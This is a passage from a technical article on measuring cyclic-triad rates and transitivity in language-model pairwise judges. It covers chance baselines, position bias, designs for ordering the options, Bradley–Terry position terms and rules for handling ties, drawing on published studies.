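Here ν is the number of degrees of freedom, which sets the shape of the chi-square distribution and need not be a whole number. With these values, the distribution has the right mean, variance and skew. The bracket is how far the number of cyclic triads falls below the average, so fewer cycles give a larger χ². Because of this, software can easily report the wrong tail, so a researcher looking for consistency should check that a perfect ranking gets a small p-value.

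*d* is always a whole number, but a chi-square variable can take any positive value, so the usual correction when testing for few cycles is to replace *d* with *d* + ½. In the example, ν is 210/9 = 23.3 and χ² is 8/3 × (8.75 − 4.5) + 23.3 = 34.7. The p-value is about 6.1%, close to the exact 6.9%. Without the correction it would be 4.5%, and the normal approximation gives 4.9% even with the correction. Either would wrongly make the result significant at the 5% level. According to the R documentation, the chi-square approximation may be wrong for fewer than eight items, but exact probabilities are easy to look up for those cases.

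Simulation avoids the formulas. A program flips a coin for every pair, calculates the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated tournaments that are at least as consistent as the model's. The R function simulates 2,000 tournaments by default. That would estimate the example's 6.9% with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and 50,000 tournaments would reduce the standard error to about 0.1 points.

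Simulation works for any measure, including those with no known formula. It also handles missing comparisons. If a researcher asked about only 300 of the 435 pairs among 30 items, the program should flip coins for only those 300 pairs, so that the simulated tournaments have the same gaps as the real one.

### Pooling many small tournaments

A study with only a few items per question can still produce strong evidence if it has many questions. Suppose a judge compares five answers to each of ten questions. No single question can give a significant result, but the ten tournaments contain 100 triads. Coin flips would make 25 of these cyclic on average. The variances of separate tournaments add, so the standard deviation is √(10 × 10 × 3/16), or 4.3. If the judge produces 14 cyclic triads in total, the p-value is about 1%.

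The researcher could instead count how many of the ten tournaments have no cycles. Coin flips would produce 1.2 such tournaments on average, and four or more only 2.2% of the time. This method ignores the difference between a tournament with one cyclic triad and one with five, so it usually needs more data. But it can be more sensitive if the judge ranks some questions perfectly and answers the rest at random.

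If the tournaments have different numbers of items, the total number of cyclic triads should be compared with the total expected number. Averaging ζ would mix scores with different chance baselines, such as 0.75 for sets of three items and 0.25 for sets of ten.

A pooled p-value also doesn't show which questions the judge was consistent on. In the ten-question example, the judge could have reached its total of 14 cycles by ranking four sets with no cycles and producing about as many as random choice would, or slightly fewer, on the other six. Comparing the distribution of cyclic triads across the questions with the exact distribution for five items would help to show this.

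### Rescaling the rate against chance

With enough items, a p-value is a poor measure of how consistent a chooser is. For 30 items, the chi-square approximation gives a 5% significance threshold of about 965 cyclic triads, or 23.8% of all triads, which is barely below the 25% expected from random choice. A chooser with a true ranking that picked the higher item only 61% of the time would produce about the same rate on average. Researchers therefore also need a measure of how far the choices are from random.

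Biologists who study dominance in animal groups have faced the same problem. Their tournaments record which animal in each pair gives way to the other. Shizuka and McDonald define an index called triangle transitivity, which rescales the share of triads that are transitive so that coin flips score 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1:

triangle transitivity = 4 × (share of transitive triads − 0.75).

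This equals 1 − 4r, where r is the triad cycle rate. The dog scores 0, and the seven-item example scores 1 − 4 × 4/35, or 0.54, which is a little over halfway from coin flips to a perfect ranking.

Correcting ζ for chance gives the same index, 1 − 4r. In the example, ζ is 0.714 and its average under coin flips is 0.375, so the corrected value is (0.714 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the chance average and 1 is perfect consistency. The number of items cancels out, which removes the main objection to comparing ζ across sets of different sizes. For large sets the correction makes almost no difference, because ζ is close to 1 − 4r.

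The rescaled index is negative when a tournament has more cycles than coin flips produce on average. Its lowest possible value is −3 for three items, −0.6 for seven and about −0.03 for 100. A small negative score may therefore be close to the most cyclic result possible in a large set, but not in a small one.

Research on animals also suggests a limit to what the coin-flip baseline can reveal. McDonald and Shizuka (2012) examined the orderliness of 40 published datasets on species from ants to elephants. *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies* (Shizuka and McDonald, 2015) compared data published over 80 years and found high frequencies of transitive triads in nearly all groups. When almost every group is far from chance, another significant result adds little. It is more useful to ask how far from chance each group is and what produces the order.

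### What a result better than chance proves

A significant result rules out the explanation that the model chose between the items in each pair as if by flipping a fair coin independently each time. It doesn't establish that the model has preferences about the items, because several other ways of choosing also produce few cycles.

Suppose every prompt shows the two items in alphabetical order, and the model always picks the first. A then beats every other item, B beats every item except A, and so on. The tournament has no cycles and ζ is 1, even though the choices reflect only alphabetical order. Pokharel and colleagues describe a chooser that draws a random ranking at the start of each round and answers every question according to it. This chooser also never produces a cycle within a round, but its rankings are unrelated from one round to the next.

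A result close to 25% also does not establish that the model is choosing at random. It could come from a pattern like the rock, paper, scissors tournament, or from a chooser with real preferences who was unlucky or made one mistake that created many cycles, as in the seven-item example. In a small tournament, far more cycles than chance would produce would be evidence of a pattern. For example, only 0.13% of random seven-item tournaments reach the maximum of 14 cyclic triads.

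If a model samples its answers, a researcher can test more directly whether they are coin flips by asking about every pair again. In a seven-item tournament, coin flips would repeat an average of 10.5 of the 21 results, and would repeat 15 or more only 3.9% of the time. This test can detect a stable cyclic preference as well as a stable ranking, because it measures only whether the answers repeat. Like the count of cycles, though, it cannot distinguish a preference for an item from a preference for its position in the prompt.

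## Controlling for the order in which options are shown

Changing the order of the options can reveal a position bias that repeating the question can't, because a judge can favor one position and still repeat its verdicts almost perfectly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 language models judge pairs of chatbot answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that a judge always repeats its verdicts. But when every pair appeared in both orders, Qwen 3 8B picked one position 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would have picked each position half the time.

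### What position bias does to the cycle rate

A judge that always picks the first option can look perfectly consistent, random or indifferent, depending only on how the researcher orders the options. If every prompt follows one fixed listing order, such as the alphabetical order in the earlier example, the judge produces no cycles. If the researcher picks the order at random for each pair, the winner of each pair is also random, so the expected triad cycle rate is 25%. If the researcher asks about every pair in both orders and averages the answers, every pair is a tie.

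Most biased judges follow position only some of the time. Suppose a judge follows position with probability q and otherwise picks the higher item in a true ranking. With random order, following position gives the wrong item half the time, so each result contradicts the ranking with probability e = q/2. If the ranking is A, B, C, the triad is cyclic when only the result for A and C is wrong, or when the other two results are wrong and that one is right. The probability is

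(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e) = (q/2)(1 − q/2).

At q = 0.4 this is 16%, or an average of 5.6 cyclic triads in a seven-item tournament.

With a fixed listing order, the cycle rate depends on how closely the listing matches the true ranking. If the two match exactly, following position never causes an error and there are no cycles. If the listing is the exact reverse of the ranking, each result is wrong with probability q, and the cycle rate is q(1 − q) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The average over all possible listings is q(1 − q)/2, or 12%. A researcher who uses one fixed order without knowing the true ranking can't tell which rate to expect.

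### A cycle made by position alone

Position bias can also create a cycle without any randomness. Suppose a judge gives item A a score of 0, B a score of 0.6 and C a score of 1.2. The judge adds 1 to the score of whichever option comes first and picks the option with the higher total. If the researcher always lists A before B and B before C, A beats B by 1 to 0.6 and B beats C by 1.6 to 1.2, but C beats A in either order.

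The judge picks A over B, by 1 to 0.6, and B over C, by 1.6 to 1.2. But it picks C over A, by 1.2 to 1, even with the bonus added to A's total. These choices form a cycle, which would recur every time the three questions were asked. The cycle arises because the bonus is larger than the gap between neighbours but smaller than the gap between A and C.

If the researcher reverses the order in which the options are listed, C beats B by 2.2 to 0.6, B beats A by 1.6 to 0, and C beats A by 2.2 to 0. These choices give the ranking C, B, A, which is correct, but a judge that always picks the first option would have made the same three choices. A ranking without cycles from one listing order therefore doesn't prove that position has no effect.

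The table shows how often the three items form a cycle under each arrangement. For the last column, the researcher puts the judge's scores and bonus into the Bradley–Terry formula and records one sampled answer per pair.

| Order of the options | Cycles without randomness | Cycles with sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, B, C | 100% | 27% |
| Always C, B, A | 0% | 9% |
| Random for each pair | 25% | 21% |
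| Any order, if the judge had no position bias | 0% | 19% |

When answers are sampled, listing the options as A, B, C produces more cycles than coin flips would, even though the judge has a true ranking. The reverse listing makes the same judge look more consistent than it would without bias.

### How strong the bias is

Position bias varies widely between models. Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have also compared, to measure how far each model's rate of picking the first answer was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased, with a difference of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 8.3 for GPT-5.4. The researchers turned off reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, so these figures may not apply when reasoning is on.

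A judge's average position bias can be small even when its bias on individual pairs is large, because it may favour the first option on some pairs and the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly different from half. But position bias was significant on 24 of the 29 questions when each was tested separately.

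Counting the verdicts that change when the order is reversed avoids this problem. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges this way. The median share of verdicts that changed was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench.

Both the direction and the strength of position bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but the second option on SummEval, a set of text summaries, according to *BayesJudge* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight bias on MT-Bench but a very strong one towards the second summary on SummEval. A researcher therefore has to measure position bias on the tournament's own prompts rather than use an estimate from another task.

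Position affects choices even when neither option is better. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, asked 42 models to choose between ordinary words, such as "river" and "forest". The models picked the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% of the time in the reverse order. The average, 67.5%, measures the position bias. The two figures differ because the words that came first in the original order were also somewhat more popular. The models chose those words 58% of the time averaged over both orders, but testing only the original order would have put their popularity at 76%.

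### Choosing an order design

A fixed order needs only one question per pair. It makes sense when the model will always see the options in that order, for example when a new answer always follows the current best one. It can also serve as a control, as in the study by Chawla and colleagues, because it keeps position constant when a question is repeated. But it can turn position bias into a ranking or a cycle, so the resulting cycle rate is weak evidence about preferences among the items.

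Random order takes the same amount of compute, and it makes a judge that only follows position produce the same results as coin flips. Position bias alone therefore cannot make a tournament look significantly more consistent than chance, but it does add cycles that look just like those from random errors. Pokharel and colleagues randomized the order for each comparison when they had models rank 30 homeless households or 30 emergency patients. If the models sometimes followed position, the reported cycle rates are higher than the models' preferences among the people would produce.

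Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of queries, but it shows which verdicts depend on position and lets the researcher average the two choice probabilities. Suppose a judge would pick A over B with probability 0.55 if position had no effect, and coming first adds 0.15 to an option's probability. The judge then picks A with probability 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, which averages to 0.55. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that averaging cancels the position effect exactly for any number of options, as long as each position adds a fixed amount and each option appears in each position once. *Hearing the Order* (2025) notes that averaging over different orders consistently reduces position bias in multiple-choice tests but requires more computation.

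A fixed addition can't be exactly right for probabilities near 0 or 1, because it would push them out of range. If the bonus instead applies to the scores, as in the A, B, C example, the average is closer to one half than the unbiased probability would be. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that the average still stays on the correct side of one half. In the example, the averaged probability of choosing B over A is 0.62, compared with 0.65 for a judge without position bias, and that of choosing C over A is 0.73, compared with 0.77. A tournament built from these averages ranks the options correctly, with no cycle.

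Averaging verdicts instead of probabilities loses more information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether judges favour answers from their own model family, scored a pair as a tie if the two orders gave different winners. This removed the effect of pure position-following, but also any family preference on those pairs. The measured preference was 6.7 percentage points overall and 21.1 points on the pairs where both orders agreed. The researchers warn that the higher figure is not a corrected estimate, because the pairs with stable verdicts are not a random sample. Cycle rates have the same problem, since pairs with stable verdicts tend to have a clear winner, and triads made only of such pairs will probably contain fewer cycles than other triads.

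A researcher who has answers in both orders can also build one complete tournament from a fixed listing order and another from its reverse, then look for triads that form the same cycle, in the same direction, in both. A bonus for position cannot produce such a triad. Suppose A beats B in both orders, and the option listed first gets a bonus b. Then A's score plus b is higher than B's score, and A's score is higher than B's score plus b. Adding the two inequalities cancels the bonuses and leaves A's score higher than B's. If B also beats C in both orders, and C beats A, then B's score must be higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. The argument works even if the bonus differs from pair to pair. It assumes that the winners come from exact choice probabilities or many repetitions, because with single sampled answers, random error could produce the same cycle twice.

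### The reversal test

A verdict can change with the order because of position bias, or because the judge made a random error in one of its two answers. Awuni and colleagues point out that random error has a limit. Suppose a judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred item with probability p, independently in each order. The two verdicts differ if exactly one of them is an error, which has probability

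2p(1 − p).

If a judge ignores the order and picks a given option with probability p, independently each time, the chance that it reverses its verdict when the order is swapped is 2p(1 − p). This chance is highest when p is one half, where it equals one half. If p varies between pairs, the average still cannot exceed one half. So a judge that reverses more than half its verdicts must be responding to the order, unless the excess is a sampling fluctuation.

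Awuni and colleagues tested judges from four families of open-weight models on 4,656 pairs, each shown in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. If Gemma's judges had no preference between the answers and only favoured the first position, they would have to pick the first answer about 88% of the time to reverse this often. Gemma's rate is far above the 50% limit. Yi's is only 3.4 percentage points above it, and the standard error at 50% is about 1.5 points for the 1,164 pairs each family judged.

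A reversal rate below 50% does not rule out position bias. A judge that picks the first item with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows a true ranking always picks the better item when it comes first. When the worse item comes first, the judge picks it 40% of the time, so swapping the order reverses 40% of its verdicts. A judge with no position bias that picks its preferred item 72% of the time also reverses about 40% of its verdicts.

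The direction of the reversals can help to distinguish these two judges. A judge that makes random errors will pick the first option in both orders as often as it picks the second in both, while a judge that follows the first position will pick the first much more often. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose position bias *BayesJudge* describes as negligible, the counts were 68 and 38. Even there, random error would produce a difference at least that large less than 1% of the time.

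But comparing directions misses a judge that favours the first option on half the pairs and the second on the other half. To detect that, a researcher can ask each question at least twice in each order. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks A over B when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that it does so when B comes first. Two answers in different orders disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two answers in the same order disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂). The rate between orders exceeds the average rate within orders by exactly

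(p₁ − p₂)².

The disagreement rate between orders minus the average rate within an order is zero if the only cause is random error, and positive if the order changes the choice probability in either direction. For the judge with q = 0.4, the rate is 40% between orders and 24% within them. For the judge without position bias, it is 40% in both cases.

### A position term in the Bradley–Terry model

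Instead of averaging out the bias, a researcher can estimate it together with the items' scores. Cai and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra number, *b*, for each judge. Their version adds *b* to the difference between the two items' scores when A comes first and subtracts it when A comes second:

log-odds of A over B = score of A − score of B ± *b*.

The log-odds of a choice with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so even odds give 0. The judge favours the option shown first if *b* is positive and the one shown second if *b* is negative.

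The main advantage of including a position term is that the estimates stay reliable when some orders are more common than others. Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges on data in which only 5% of the comparisons had the less common order. A ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while rankings that included the position term stayed about as good as with balanced orders.

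However, the position term has a serious weakness for measuring cycles if every pair appears in only one order. Cai and colleagues prove that comparing three items with one another is enough to estimate *b*, even if no pair is reversed. In the A, B, C example, the listing A, B, C gives log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and −0.2 for A over C. Without position bias, the first two numbers would add up to the third. They exceed it by 1, which the formula correctly attributes to the bonus. But a judge with a real cyclic preference and no position bias could have the same log-odds, and the formula would then wrongly attribute the cycle to position.

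Reversing the order of each pair helps distinguish real cycles from those caused by position bias. A real cycle stays the same when the order changes, and the estimate of the position term *b* falls to zero. Position bias changes the log-odds by 2*b*. The fitted scores always form a ranking, so the position term cannot be used to count cycles, but it helps estimate how many cycles a ranking, random error and position bias would produce together. To get this estimate, the researcher simulates answers from the fitted model, using the same orders as in the real prompts, and compares the simulated cycle rate with the observed one.

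### Labels and wording

Prompts often label the options, for example as 1 and 2, and a model may favour a label as well as a position. If the label 1 always goes with the first position, averaging the two orders cancels both biases but does not separate them. If each item keeps its label when the order changes, averaging cancels only the position bias. Asking about each pair in four prompts, with both orders and both assignments of labels, separates the two effects.

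The rest of the wording should stay the same throughout a tournament. Alonso found that one short sentence before the question could determine the answer. Models chose "bitter" over "sweet" 10% of the time without such a sentence, but almost 100% of the time after one about black coffee. Wording that varies from pair to pair can create cycles in the same way as a changing order.

### Position and cycles in two older judges

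Xu and colleagues examined how much position bias contributes to intransitive choices. Their judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are several generations old, so their rates of intransitivity are a poor guide to current models, but few studies separate the causes in as much detail. From 20 models, the researchers chose four groups of three, some more closely matched in performance than others. For each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, the judge compared each pair of answers within a group four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four choice probabilities.

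They counted a pair as a tie if the average was between 0.475 and 0.525. They also repeated the analysis without this rule, so that nearly every pair had a winner.

| Performance of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large gaps | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large gap, then small gap | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
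| Small gap, then large gap | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Two small gaps | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The 25% baseline does not apply to the rates with ties, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rates do not show that it chooses almost at random. Three pairs that can each be a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes. The rule counts 14 of these as non-transitive, but only two of the 14 are cycles. For example, a triad counts as non-transitive if A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. The chance rate under this rule depends on how often the judge ties. If it ties at random on half the pairs and picks a winner at random for the rest, 59% of triads are non-transitive. If it ties on 92% of pairs, the rate is 21%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages were concentrated near one half, so its high rates could come mostly from ties.

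The rates without ties count cycles almost exclusively, so they are the ones to compare with 25%. All are below 3%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate is not good evidence of sound judgment. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging had removed its position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided many of the results. Such biases can keep the rate low, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle.

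To isolate the effect of position, the researchers separated the instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the options changed from the rest. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three models with similar performance, its verdicts were stable on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of these 217 was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588 (11.4%). The more the choice probabilities changed with the order, the more often GPT-4-Turbo's choices were non-transitive.

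The one remaining case also counted without the tie rule, so it was a real cycle in the recorded choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that such cases arise because the judge applies several criteria that can conflict, as in rock, paper, scissors. One instruction out of 217 is weak evidence for this. With another prompt, which told the judge to explain its reasoning and gave it a checklist of criteria, they found that five of the 268 instructions with stable verdicts were non-transitive.

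Using both orders instead of a random one reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for the models with similar performance. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the number rose slightly. The tie rule may explain this, because averaging the two orders turned many of its verdicts into ties, which can themselves make a triad non-transitive. When all 20 models were compared by their average win rates, there was no cycle with both orders and repeated questions. But with one question per pair in a random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude-3-Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

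A judge with less position bias can still produce more cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo explained its reasoning before choosing, the number of instructions with stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles counted without the tie rule rose from 23 to 47. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity when judges reasoned first, even though they were more accurate. This may be because a judge that has written out an argument for one answer gives that answer a probability close to 1. Averaging a few such answers gives less information about which option the judge leans towards than averaging the probabilities of a judge that answers at once.

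### Reversing the seven-item example

In the seven-item example, the model's choices follow the ranking from A to G except that it picks G over B. Suppose G was shown first in that question, and the researcher asks all 21 questions again with the two options in reverse order. The model makes the same choice in every pair except this one, where it now picks B. The second tournament is a perfect ranking, so it has none of the first tournament's four cyclic triads.

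A preference that gives the first option the same bonus in every pair cannot explain the cycles. A bonus large enough to lift G above B would also lift G above F, whose score is closer to G's. Across the two tournaments, every pair appeared at least once with the lower-ranked item first, and the model still picked the higher-ranked item in all 20 pairs other than G and B.

The remaining explanations are an order effect specific to B and G, or a random error in one of the answers. Asking about this pair several more times in each order would help to distinguish them. If each item usually wins when it comes first, the order matters for this pair. If both items win some of the time and each item's win rate is similar in the two orders, random error is the better explanation.

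## Handling ties and split verdicts

In the seven-item example, the model gave the same answer in both orders for 20 of the 21 pairs, but for B and G it picked whichever came first. When researchers combine the two sets of answers into a single record, they usually count a split verdict like this as a tie.

A judge can also declare a tie itself if the prompt allows it. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives its judge a "no preference" option because two solutions may both be right or both be wrong, and forcing a choice between them would add noise. Some judges rarely use such an option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 3,662 pairs of answers that it had scored equally when rating them individually, though one answer in each pair was better by the reference standard. It could have declared a tie but picked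 a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. With a judge like this, most ties will come from split verdicts.

### Three kinds of violation

When pairs can tie, 14 of a triad's 27 possible outcomes violate transitivity, as the previous section noted. They do so in one of three ways:

- A strict cycle is the cyclic triad of the earlier sections. It accounts for two outcomes.
- In a broken chain, A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie. There are six such outcomes.
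- In a two-tie violation, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. There are again six.

If B and G tie in the seven-item example, the four cyclic triads become four broken chains. B still beats C and C still beats G, but B now ties with G instead of losing to it. The same holds with D, E or F in place of C. The example then has no violations if only strict cycles count, and four if broken chains count too.

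*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "circular inconsistency" for both strict cycles and broken chains, so not all of its circular violations are cycles.

### When two ties and a win make sense

A two-tie violation is a contradiction only if a tie means that two items are exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so a drinker may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of preference for choosers who notice a difference only when it exceeds some threshold.

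Position bias can produce the same pattern. The judge in the previous section gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and adds a bonus of 1 to the option shown first. Asked about each pair in both orders, it splits on A and B and on B and C but picks C over A both times, because only the gap between A and C is larger than the bonus. The result is a two-tie violation, even though the judge's scores rank the three options consistently.

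A fixed threshold cannot produce either of the other violations. If A outscores B by more than the threshold, and B outscores C by more than the threshold, then A outscores C by more than twice the threshold, so A must beat C. A broken chain must have another cause, such as random error or a position bias that is stronger for some pairs than others. In the seven-item example, B beats F and F beats G in both orders, so a fixed threshold cannot explain the tie between B and G.

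Whether a tie is the right verdict also depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers have the same content and differ only in how they present citations, but as a loss of resolution when one answer is moderately better.

### The chance rates

Suppose a judge flips a fair coin each time it sees a pair, and the researcher counts split verdicts as ties. The two answers differ half the time, so each pair ties with probability 1/2, and each item wins with probability 1/4. Multiplying the number of outcomes of each kind by their probability gives

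strict cycles: 2 × (1/4)³ = 1/32, or 3.1%

broken chains: 6 × 1/2 × (1/4)² = 6/32, or 18.75%

two-tie violations: 6 × (1/2)² × 1/4 = 12/32, or 37.5%.

Together these make 19/32, or 59.4%. The same judge's chance rate is therefore 3% if only strict cycles count and 59% if all of these count. When every pair has a winner, the chance rate is 25%.

Real judges rarely split on exactly half the pairs. If each pair ties with probability *t*, independently of the others, and a coin flip decides the rest, the three rates are (1 − *t*)³/4, 3*t*(1 − *t*)²/2 and 3*t*²(1 − *t*). Their sum peaks at 59.8% when *t* is about 0.55 and falls to zero as *t* approaches 1. A judge that always picks the first-listed option splits on every pair, so every pair counts as a tie and the judge commits no violations. A low violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of pairs that tied.

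A triple with two ties and one win violates transitivity whichever item wins. The number of these violations therefore depends only on which pairs tied, and can't be used to tell which items the judge favours.

When ties are possible, the coefficient of consistency, ζ, needs a higher maximum for the number of triads that violate transitivity. Without ties, at most about a quarter of the triads in a large set can do so. Kułakowski shows that with ties the limit is 81.25%, and that in sets of up to six items every triad can violate transitivity. The worst case divides the items into two equal groups, with ties between the groups and as many cycles as possible within each. In a large set, three-quarters of the triads then have two items from one group and one from the other. Each of these has two ties and a win, which violates transitivity. A quarter of the remaining triads are cycles, which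 adds 6.25% of the total.

For seven items, at most 33 of the 35 triads can be violations. Replacing the old maximum of 14 with 33 gives the tied version of the example a coefficient of 1 − 4/33, or 0.88. The coin-flipping judge would average about 0.37, so zero does not represent chance here, just as it does not for the original ζ.

### Choosing a rule for ties

The table applies five rules to the coin-flipping judge and to the seven-item example with its one split verdict.

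| Rule | Chance rate | Seven-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ties, count strict cycles | 3.1% | 0% |
| Keep ties, count strict cycles and broken chains | 21.9% | 11.4% |
| Keep ties, count all three kinds | 59.4% | 11.4% |
| Break ties at random | 25% | 5.7% on average |
| Drop triads that contain a tie | 25% | 0% |

A prompt that allows only two answers removes declared ties but not split verdicts. The statistician H. A. David, quoted by Kułakowski, suggested telling an undecided judge to toss "a mental coin", but a language model's coin may be far from fair, since the order of the options can decide its answer. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) forced a choice on every pair and measured agreement between the two orders separately. When Mistral-7B compared summaries, 95.1% of the sampled sets of five contained no cycle, against 11.7% for coin flips, yet it gave the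 same verdict in both orders on only 59.9% of pairs. If a study recorded the other 40% as ties, and they fell on pairs at random, about 29% of triads would be two-tie violations, and the same judge could look quite inconsistent.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* breaks ties from split verdicts at random. For a coin-flipping judge, this makes each pair's result a single fair coin flip again, so the 25% baseline and the exact tables for complete tournaments apply. But random tie-breaking also turns, on average, half of all broken chains, a quarter of two-tie violations and a quarter of triads with three ties into strict cycles. In the example, the coin toss produces either no cyclic triads or four, so reporting a single toss would be misleading.

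The average over all possible tosses can be calculated with the win-total formula by counting a tie as half a win for each item, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) does when it fits Bradley–Terry scores. B then has 4.5 wins and G has 0.5, and the formula gives 2.25 cyclic triads. This is slightly too high because the formula treats each item as always getting half a win, when a toss gives one item a full win and the other none. Subtracting a quarter for each tied pair gives the exact average, which is two here.

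Averaging the judge's choice probabilities over the two orders, as in the previous section, takes into account how strongly the judge leans in each order, unlike a coin flip. Exact ties almost disappear, so the baseline for a judge without preferences is again 25%. However, a tiny difference in probability now counts as a full win, and that win will look stable if the researcher reads the same probabilities again.

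**Dropping triads with ties** leaves only triads with three clear results. For the coin-flipping judge, the only harm is losing seven-eighths of the data. For other judges, the result is badly biased, because ties tend to fall on closely matched items, and the estimate that Pokharel and colleagues use for incomplete tournaments requires pairs to be missing at random.

To see how large the bias can be, suppose half the triads consist of items the judge cannot tell apart, and the other half of items it always ranks correctly. With one forced answer per pair, 12.5% of all triads would be cyclic. If the researcher asks in both orders and drops every triad with a tie, all the triads the judge ranks correctly remain, but only an eighth of the indistinguishable ones do. The measured rate for the same judge falls to 2.8%.

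If probabilities are available, averaging is the best of these rules for studying whether a ranking fits the choices. Random tie-breaking is a reasonable substitute when they are not. In either case, publishing the share of tied pairs and the count of each kind of violation lets readers apply a different rule.

### Where the ties fall

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) counted the three kinds separately. Its six judges were a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: GPT-5.4 nano and mini, Ministral 3 with 3 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. The judges compared pairs of texts from two collections that people had already rated. They picked which of two school reading passages students would find easier, using 200 passages from CLEAR, and which of two student essays was better, using 200 essays from ASAP 2.0. Each pair appeared in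 both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

No judge produced a strict cycle on either collection. Broken chains made up 0% to 4.9% of triads, and two-tie violations made up 3.6% to 29.3%. The absence of cycles is not conclusive, because the samples seem to have been small. The percentages are consistent with totals of 243 triads for the passages and 225 for the essays, out of the 1.3 million that 200 texts can form. If the triads were independent, a true cycle rate of about 1% could still produce no cycles among 243.

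The mix of violations suggests that the judges could not separate close texts but ranked distant ones well. The table compares four of the twelve results with a simple alternative, a judge that follows a true ranking but ties on a randomly chosen share *t* of pairs. For this judge, the expected share of two-tie violations is 3*t*²(1 − *t*), and the expected share of broken chains is *t*(1 − *t*)², since the tie must fall between the highest and the lowest of the three texts.

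| Judge and texts | Tied pairs | Two-tie violations | If ties were random | Broken chains | If ties were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, passages | 20% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, passages | 78% | 27.2% | 40.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, essays | 21% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 4.9% | 13.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B, essays | 17% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Broken chains are much rarer than they would be if ties were random, as expected if ties occur mainly between neighbours in the ranking. GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts are also consistent with this. Among the quarter of passage pairs that people had rated furthest apart, it gave the same verdict in both orders 96% of the time, compared with only 66% for the closest quarter.

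Across the twelve results, the share of non-transitive triads correlated at 0.93 with the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options. Brocai and Becker conclude that this kind of non-transitivity is largely the same indecision measured again. The formula for two-tie violations supports their conclusion, because its value rises with *t* until two-thirds of pairs are tied.

They also tested whether non-transitivity identifies bad judges. They fitted a ranking of the texts from each judge's verdicts and compared it with the human one. Judges with more violations tended to rank less accurately (a correlation of −0.61), but this was not significant after correcting for the five measures tested (p = 0.17). With twelve results from six judges, the test could detect only a strong relationship, so a moderate one remains quite possible. On the passages, 27% of Gemma 3 4B's triads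 were non-transitive, compared with 11% of GPT-5.4 nano's, but their rankings agreed with the human one almost equally well (0.68 and 0.69). Consistency on the pairs furthest apart was much more strongly correlated with ranking accuracy (0.90).

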